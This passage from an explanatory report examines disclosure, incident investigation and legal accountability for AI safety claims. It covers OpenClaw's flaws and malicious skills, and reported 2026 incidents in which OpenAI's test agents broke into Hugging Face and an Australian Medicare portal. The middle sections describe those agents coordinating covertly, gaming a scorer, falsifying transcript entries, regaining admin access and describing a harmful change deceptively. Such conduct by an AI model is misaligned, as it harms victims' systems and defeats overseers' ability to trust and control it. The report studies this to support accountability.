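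- When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, people can quickly check whether it works on open code. Testing a closed product for it takes longer, which can delay both attackers and defenders.
- Vendors may keep quiet about flaws to protect earlier promises or to avoid the cost of fixing them. Anderson once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and its departments spent the whole time arguing about whose fault it was.
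- Governments may want to use a flaw for a while before the vendor fixes it.
- An attacker needs only one flaw, whereas defenders have to find them all. If a system has a million flaws that each turn up once in a billion hours, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours has only a 0.1% chance of having found that particular one.
- Users may be more willing to report flaws to a cooperative project than to a company, or they may leave the work to others.

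Anderson concluded that little may get done without the threat of eventual publication. OpenAI's terms seem to weaken that threat, since testers need the company's agreement to publish and might lose their legal protection if they state a deadline.

### Fixing hosted and downloaded models

K/t applies to software whose flaws stay fixed, and a language model's don't always. A developer can't remove a jailbreak by deleting a line of code. It can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may block the reported wording and not similar requests. Retraining may also introduce new flaws. More testing would then reduce the failure rate more slowly than K/t predicts, or not at all.

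When a developer does find a fix, it can deploy the fix faster if it hosts the model. OpenAI can change the assistant on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once. If the assistant leaks files, the company can switch off its file access the same day.

A developer can't fix flaws in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new kinds of flaws in them, such as deception or hidden motives. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but pointed out that OpenAI could no longer enforce safeguards on the released models or revoke access to them. The company could use the findings to improve its next model or publish a corrected file, but existing copies would keep their flaws unless their owners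 replaced them. She also wanted OpenAI to explain which findings led to changes, because outsiders couldn't otherwise tell whether the contest had made anything safer.

A downloaded copy of a model doesn't benefit from later testing unless its user updates it. Publishing a flaw protects users who update, but it also helps attackers exploit copies that haven't been updated. However, people running open models don't have to wait for the developer to fix a flaw. They can add their own filter or retrain the model, and others can check the result.

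A closed developer can leave a flaw in place without anyone outside noticing. Public catalogues make this harder for ordinary software, because each listed flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number that anyone can look up. OpenAI assigns these numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its servers, and never to jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour. Leaving out server flaws is sensible, since users can't install those fixes themselves. But much of what goes wrong with a hosted model therefore never appears in the catalogue, whether or not the company fixed it.

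The tester who found the email flaw can at least repeat the test after OpenAI announces a fix. If the assistant now leaks files in none of 20 attempts, the flaw has clearly become less common, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%. The tester should run more attempts and vary the wording, in case the fix blocks only the reported message. Other users can't run these tests until someone publishes the details of the flaw.

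### OpenClaw in 2026

OpenClaw, a popular open project, had these problems. It connects a language model to the user's files, browser and messaging services so that the model can carry out tasks. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and took its present name in late January 2026. By then it was attracting large numbers of users and security researchers, but it had no mature process for handling reports of flaws.

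Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, count 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April:

| Period | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 13 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5 |

The first group came from a coordinated audit. The second arrived while developers were still merging fixes for the first. The totals depend on who is counting. *ASTELD* (2026), a study of AI agents, reports just over 100 advisories in public trackers during OpenClaw's first five months of wide popularity. A high count also partly reflects how many people were looking, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw was less safe than a closed agent whose flaw reports stayed private.

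Outsiders found several of the worst early flaws. According to the security company Tenable, a researcher at the firm depthfirst found one that could let an attacker take over a user's computer, and SlowMist and other firms found that many users had left their control pages open to the internet. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026), an anonymous and therefore weak source, reports that the project fixed the takeover flaw in version 2026.1.29 and another serious flaw in version 2026.1.30. If those version numbers are dates, the fixes came out on consecutive days, but we can't tell from them how long the project had known about either flaw.

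Releasing a fix didn't protect people who failed to install it. *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, of which more than 15,000, or about 3%, could be completely taken over through known flaws.

A separate problem was OpenClaw's "skills", add-ons that other people publish on a registry called ClawHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills between 27 January and 1 February, many of them posing as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security firm Koi, which used an OpenClaw agent to help with the search, found 341, and that 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign.

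Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that one harmful skill reached ClawHub's front page before its removal. Anyone could publish a skill there, so a popular listing didn't prove that anyone had checked it. OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*, another anonymous page, counts 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or nearly 8%. It also says that ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and that Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, added a way for users to report them.

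Little evidence exists on whether commercially run versions of OpenClaw did better. A company that hosts OpenClaw can install a security fix for all its customers at once, which should help with flaws in the program itself. But OpenClaw Launchpad points out that Kimi Claw, a hosted version, also used ClawHub, so its customers were exposed to the same harmful skills as people who ran OpenClaw on their own computers. A business that pays for a hosted agent should therefore ask who checks the add-ons as well as who installs the updates.

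## Finding out what happened after deployment

The tester who found the email flaw can show that an attacker could make the assistant leak files. Finding out whether anyone has done so requires searching the records of what people sent to the assistant and what it did. The tester doesn't have those records, and who does depends on how the model reached its users.

### Who holds the records

A developer that hosts a model can log every prompt and answer, at least for a while. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept what businesses sent through its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse. If a tester reports a flaw two months after an attacker first used it, a developer with a similar limit may already have deleted its records of the earliest attacks.

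OpenAI also let approved business customers choose "zero data retention", under which it didn't store their prompts and answers. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but only the customer can then reconstruct an incident, and only if it kept its own logs. When a developer says it has found no misuse of a certain kind, the strength of that evidence depends on how much of its traffic it could have searched.

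A government can run a model on a closed network. In May 2024, Microsoft said it had set up a GPT-4 model for American intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. A developer can't see what happens on such a network unless the agency sends it records, which may be classified. If its terms forbid some uses of the model, the developer mostly has to take the agency's word that nobody has broken them.

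A downloaded model such as gpt-oss has no central record of use, although a company that runs one for its customers can log what they do. Public listings offer a rough substitute. Anyone can search Hugging Face for models whose names or descriptions advertise removed safeguards, and count the results. This count includes models that don't work as advertised, and it includes the same altered model several times if people have uploaded it in different compressed formats. It misses altered copies that people keep private. It also doesn't measure use, since one listing might serve a single curious student or a criminal group.

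### What misuse reports reveal

Some developers publish reports on users they have caught misusing their models. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. These reports help defenders because they describe how real attackers work. Outsiders can sometimes check parts of them, if a victim comes forward or fake accounts are still visible on another site.

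OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. There were about 80 such networks in total if its monitoring catches half of them, or about 800 if it catches one in twenty. An outsider would need the logs, the detection rules and a definition of "network" to tell which estimate is closer, and even OpenAI can't count the networks its monitoring misses. A rise in the number disrupted could mean more misuse or better detection.

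In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered real organisations' systems during internal training and testing, not customer use. The incidents show how much a developer can overlook in its own records.

### Hugging Face finds an intruder

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It knew that an AI agent system had carried out the intrusion through many thousands of separate actions, but did not know which model powered the agents.

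OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents in this announcement. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to strange behaviour in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but they didn't connect it to the break-in. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in. It added that its own investigation had found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server.

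The server address gave Hugging Face a clue pointing to OpenAI, but it couldn't show on its own whether the intruder was OpenAI's agents or someone else using a hacked OpenAI machine. The credentials on OpenAI's side made the link much stronger. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. By late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.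 OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

### Six days on site

On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page report and the outside investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators were two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they are unusually frank about what they could and couldn't see.

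OpenAI and METR first planned a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) for it, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule that included agents that had used the main message board during the incident. Without the overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The first visit alone would have given them about a fifth of those transcripts, selected by the company they were investigating.

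They checked the larger set by sampling 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 is only just large enough to support that, since even a perfect result would be compatible with a true share of about 96%. The check is still much better than accepting the company's assurance that the set was complete.

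The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mostly seemed to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had said in its post of 21 July that the models broke in to get the solutions to their test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Locking away the answers therefore wouldn't have removed the agents' reason to attack.

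OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into each system, whether OpenAI had investigated properly, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. They also covered only 26 June to 13 July, so they excluded the warnings from May.

OpenAI's technical report also describes a later episode. On 19 July, agents running another internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. That model was not meant for release either, but it came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product. OpenAI had stated on 28 July that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The statement is compatible with the later episode because it is only about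 Hugging Face. METR saw no transcripts from that episode and couldn't comment on it.

### Letting the suspect read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That is 400 times what OpenAI was offering an ordinary safety researcher a year earlier. (METR took no payment for the work itself.)

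The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, though it powered only about 5% of the attacking agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but made mistakes. One missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to write from the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an attacking agent gave an innocent description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

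METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. The investigators spot-checked what they could and had to rely on the agents for much of the rest. Their broad findings, such as that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack, rest on so many records that a few errors wouldn't overturn them. Individual anecdotes and claims about what the agents intended deserve less weight. Having another company's model read the transcripts too would have been a sensible check, although OpenAI might have objected to sharing them.

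The records were also open to doubt. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, because agents had practised making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. The cases that METR found were small and obvious. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

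Limited access left other gaps. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had closed off even to its own researchers. They saw one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's attestation that nothing critical was missing from the days after it. They couldn't establish how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which it could do in this investigation.

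OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from what is disclosed in the report. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. This admission is a reason to treat the report's praise of OpenAI's cooperation with some caution.

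OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings for its report of 26 August. METR published its own report the same day, without having seen OpenAI's or set out to verify it. Where the two reports agree on those findings, they may reflect a single investigation and so not confirm each other.

### Did closed models hinder the defenders?

After the break-in, people who favour open models argued that the restrictions on closed ones had hindered the defenders and that an open-weight model had solved the problem. Hugging Face's own account supports this. It had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack, and it first tried leading models through commercial services. The material was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model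 from Z.AI, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It didn't have to send any of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside its systems.

In its post of 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had begun its reconstruction with open models before the two companies' teams made contact. METR's investigators had the same trouble at OpenAI's offices, where filters against cyberattacks at first interfered with their analysis of the transcripts. OpenAI then gave them a version without the filters, which METR calls crucial to its work.

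METR's experience also shows that a defender can use a closed model instead of an open-weight one if the developer lifts the restrictions. OpenAI put Hugging Face on its list of trusted users for this purpose soon afterwards. But a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval, so it has to arrange access beforehand. Even then, it would be sending stolen credentials to someone else's servers. Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines, which suits a company with the hardware and staff to run one.

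Hugging Face's business depends on sharing open models, so it had an interest in telling the story this way. It didn't name the providers or say how many requests they had blocked, but it did write that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". At the time, it thought the attacker might have been using an unrestricted open-weight model or a closed one that someone had tricked. In fact, the attackers were closed models whose developer had switched off the safeguards for a test. The break-in is therefore little evidence of whether those safeguards stop attackers. METR thinks the safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its remit.

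### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government system three weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and nobody had noticed. An internal model had been asked to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When it had trouble getting the figures, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal is separate from the systems that hold individual claims, and OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

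OpenAI discovered this in August, when the Hugging Face break-in led it to review old training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages, released to the Australian parliament in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11–13 July | 19 June (18 June in the US) |
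| The victim notices | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, on reading OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connects it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September, from the prime minister |

The Medicare break-in became public 97 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had the evidence in its records but hadn't found it. For at least 29 more, it knew about the break-in but hadn't told the Australian government. The prime minister announced the break-in 14 days after OpenAI emailed the government.

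Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the second delay to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI had already apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

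The extra weeks don't seem to have made OpenAI's account reliable. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for ministers repeated this eight days later. By the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026). OpenAI may have learned more by then, or may have meant different things by "credentials", but anyone relying on the first notice would have been misinformed.

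The government's handling added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security flaws, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't open the message for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until 19 September. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Officials needed some time to secure the portal, but it was already offline by then, so their remaining interest was largely in controlling how the news came out.

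The Hugging Face case became public much faster mainly because the company caught the intruder itself. It had its own logs, knew how to read them and could publish without asking anyone. The attack was also much easier to notice because hundreds of agents were at work over a weekend. Services Australia detected nothing. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face case had prompted it to look. If Hugging Face's monitoring had failed that week, Australians might still not know about the June breach.

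In the review that followed, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day by October to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records. It had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but outsiders can't check whether that number is complete. They also can't check Anthropic's statement at the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. An affected organisation can search its own logs for the relevant dates, but it may not have kept those logs or may not know what to look for.

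OpenAI could carry out such a search because the agents had run on its own machines and it had kept the records. If a downloaded open-weight model had broken into the Medicare portal, there would have been no central archive to search in August and probably no email in September. Hugging Face protected its data during its investigation by running GLM-5.2 privately, but an intruder who ran the model at home would have the same privacy.

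## Holding someone to account for a false or broken claim

If an investigation shows that a safety claim was false or that a developer broke a promise, outsiders can embarrass the developer, a client may get some of its money back, and a government can stop buying the product. A regulator may be able to impose a fine, and a court can order the developer to change what it does. The table lists these responses roughly in order of force.

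| Means | Who can use it, and against whom | What they have to prove | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Anyone, against anyone with a name to lose | Enough to convince readers | Arena rewrote its testing policy after a critical study |
| Contract | A client or supplier, against the other party | A breach of a written term, and usually a loss | Little that outsiders can see, because settlements are often confidential |
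| Procurement | A government or other large buyer, against its suppliers | Nothing, to choose another product; legal grounds, to ban a supplier | The Pentagon began removing Anthropic's models from its systems |
| Regulator | An agency or attorney general, against developers the law covers | A breach of a specific legal duty | California's subpoena to OpenAI, which preceded a lawsuit |
| Court | Anyone with a legal claim, against a defendant within the court's reach | In most civil cases, that the claim is more likely true than not | A ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon, and a later one against it |

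### Open projects and the missing defendant

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence provides the model "as is". Under the standard text, nobody promises that the work is fit for any purpose, and contributors aren't liable for damage unless the law requires it, for instance after a deliberate or grossly negligent act. Anyone who passes the work on may sell a warranty, but only on their own behalf. A business that wants a warranty for free software therefore has to pay a supplier for one.

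Some developers add rules to their licences, but these bind the user. Meta's Llama licences banned certain uses and let Meta end the licence of anyone who broke the terms. They gave users no matching right against Meta if one of its safety claims was false.

An open community relies on other sanctions. People can publish the failed test, stop using the project or refuse to contribute to it. Without going to court, a hosting platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks its rules. Removal makes the model harder to find but doesn't delete existing copies.

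Users can also copy a project and continue it without its maintainers, which is called forking. In 2014, researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Developers from the OpenBSD project decided the code was in poor shape and started their own version, LibreSSL. Negligent maintainers can therefore lose control of a project's future, although forking doesn't compensate anyone for a flaw. Forking works less well for open-weight models. A dissatisfied group can retrain Muse Glimmer, but it can't rebuild the model from scratch without Meta's training data and a great deal of computing power.

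Suppose someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uploads the result under a false name, and a criminal then uses it to attack a hospital. The criminal and the uploader may be impossible to find, and Tse and colleagues point out that the original developer can't trace the misuse to its source.

The hospital could try suing the original developer. The licence might not prevent this, since the hospital never agreed to it. But the hospital would have to persuade a court that releasing the weights was negligent and led to the attack. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if its open-weight model later enables a large attack.

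### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue over faulty software. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer can't use a licence or contract to exclude this liability towards the injured person.

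The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a volunteer's free component into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for a defect in the component.

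A company that sold a medical assistant built on Muse Glimmer would therefore be liable for the assistant's defects. Meta's liability is less clear. It gives the model away but may benefit commercially from people using its models, and courts will have to decide whether that counts as commercial activity.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. People, but not companies, can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data that they didn't use professionally. If an email assistant sends someone's private files to a stranger, the files are still intact, so the victim would probably do better under data protection law.

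### What a client can enforce

An enterprise client can negotiate for promises that an open licence doesn't give. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will work as documented. Under an indemnity, the supplier covers certain claims that other people bring against the client. AI companies commonly offer indemnities against copyright claims, but these don't help if the assistant leaks files. An audit right lets the client, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier's records or controls.

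The client should check whether the safety claim is in the contract. Many contracts include a clause saying that the written agreement replaces anything the parties said earlier. A sentence in a system card may then have no contractual force, even if it persuaded the client to sign. The contract should also name the version of the model or require notice of changes. Mishcon de Reya, whose lawyers use both open and closed models, complains that the capability of hosted services "can be downgraded at any time without notice".

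Even when a supplier clearly breaches its contract, the customer may recover little money. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for the email assistant, and a leak costs it $3 million. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, as is common, the hospital can recover at most about 7% of its loss.

The patients whose files leaked can't claim under this contract, and the hospital's audit right doesn't help them if the findings are confidential. The hospital also has little reason to publicise the flaw once the supplier has offered it a discount and a fix. A client with enough bargaining power could insist on the right to report safety failures to regulators and other users, but it would probably have to give up something else.

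### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed its contract with Anthropic. In a reversal of the usual roles, Anthropic said its model wasn't safe enough for two uses, and the department wanted the model without limits on those uses.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and couldn't directly see what the department did with the model.

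In autumn 2025 the department demanded a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called the concerns understandable but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

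The public contract text is mostly fragments: the two bans, the "all lawful uses" clause and lines from the negotiators' emails. In a January memorandum, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Readers can see what the two sides disagreed about, but not every compromise they considered.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

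The label was a kind of safety claim, and the department had to defend it in court. The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo: that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has it, and the government didn't rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Two days after signing the memo, its author emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

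Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

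The department had also labelled Anthropic under a second law. A different court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), reviews labels under that law, and it upheld this one on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who has to pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the label lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
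| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Later position | Still in effect in late September | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". The second law covers the risk that someone might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates its product when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the First Amendment, the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from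 Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the label to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed three major rulings of this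 kind since 2018.

The two courts were partly answering different factual questions. Judge Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, and the evidence was that it couldn't. The D.C. Circuit looked at what Anthropic trains into the model before delivery. The department tests each new model before using it, so it may find refusals that matter, but the experiments with planted objectives suggest that testers can miss behaviour a model has learned to conceal. Concealed behaviour is a reasonable worry about any closed model, and given the government's concession, it is hard to see why that worry should count against Anthropic in particular.

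The majority's strongest point is that if a model refuses a lawful task in the middle of an operation, the supplier's good motives won't help the soldiers. But the department could have dealt with this by buying a different product. If an openly stated limit can get a supplier labelled a security risk, other developers have a reason to keep quiet about what their models can't safely do. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but not in their other business.

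### OpenAI's terms with the same department

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published part of the text. The excerpts permit use of the system for all lawful purposes. Under them, the system won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. They also list laws that intelligence work must follow. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

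Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would have applied regardless of the department's policy. OpenAI's limit depends on that policy, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules in force at signing. If a court agreed, a later change in policy wouldn't loosen the limit.

OpenAI's terms look better on enforcement. It said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearance, whereas Anthropic had only a contractual promise. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken over his customer, but outsiders can't easily prove him wrong because they can't see how the department uses either company's model.

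### Fines, whistleblowers and audits

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information or for refusing it access to a model for evaluation. If a model is dangerous enough, the Commission can order the developer to withdraw it.

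SB 53, the Californian law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, deals with false claims more directly. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Fines could add up over many violations, but for the largest developers a single fine would matter less than a finding that they had misled people.

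To prove that a company misled the public about its internal practices, the attorney general needs someone who knows what the company did. SB 53 therefore protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. That gap could matter in cases like that of OpenAI's dismissed researchers, whom the company reportedly accused of improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration.

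Regulators can also ask for evidence before anything goes wrong. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of AI auditors. An audit could reveal a broken promise that no employee had reported. A registry can help people see who audits, but the pollution trial in Gujarat suggests that the results will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes some of the same measures but no penalties. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have had an effect, since ITPro reports that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its four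 outside assessments in November. If a company dropped its auditor, the public could do little under the accord except criticize it.

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company advertises it. If a company tells customers it follows the accord but doesn't, a state could argue that the company misled them. California is making a similar argument about OpenAI's earlier statements on safety.

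### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

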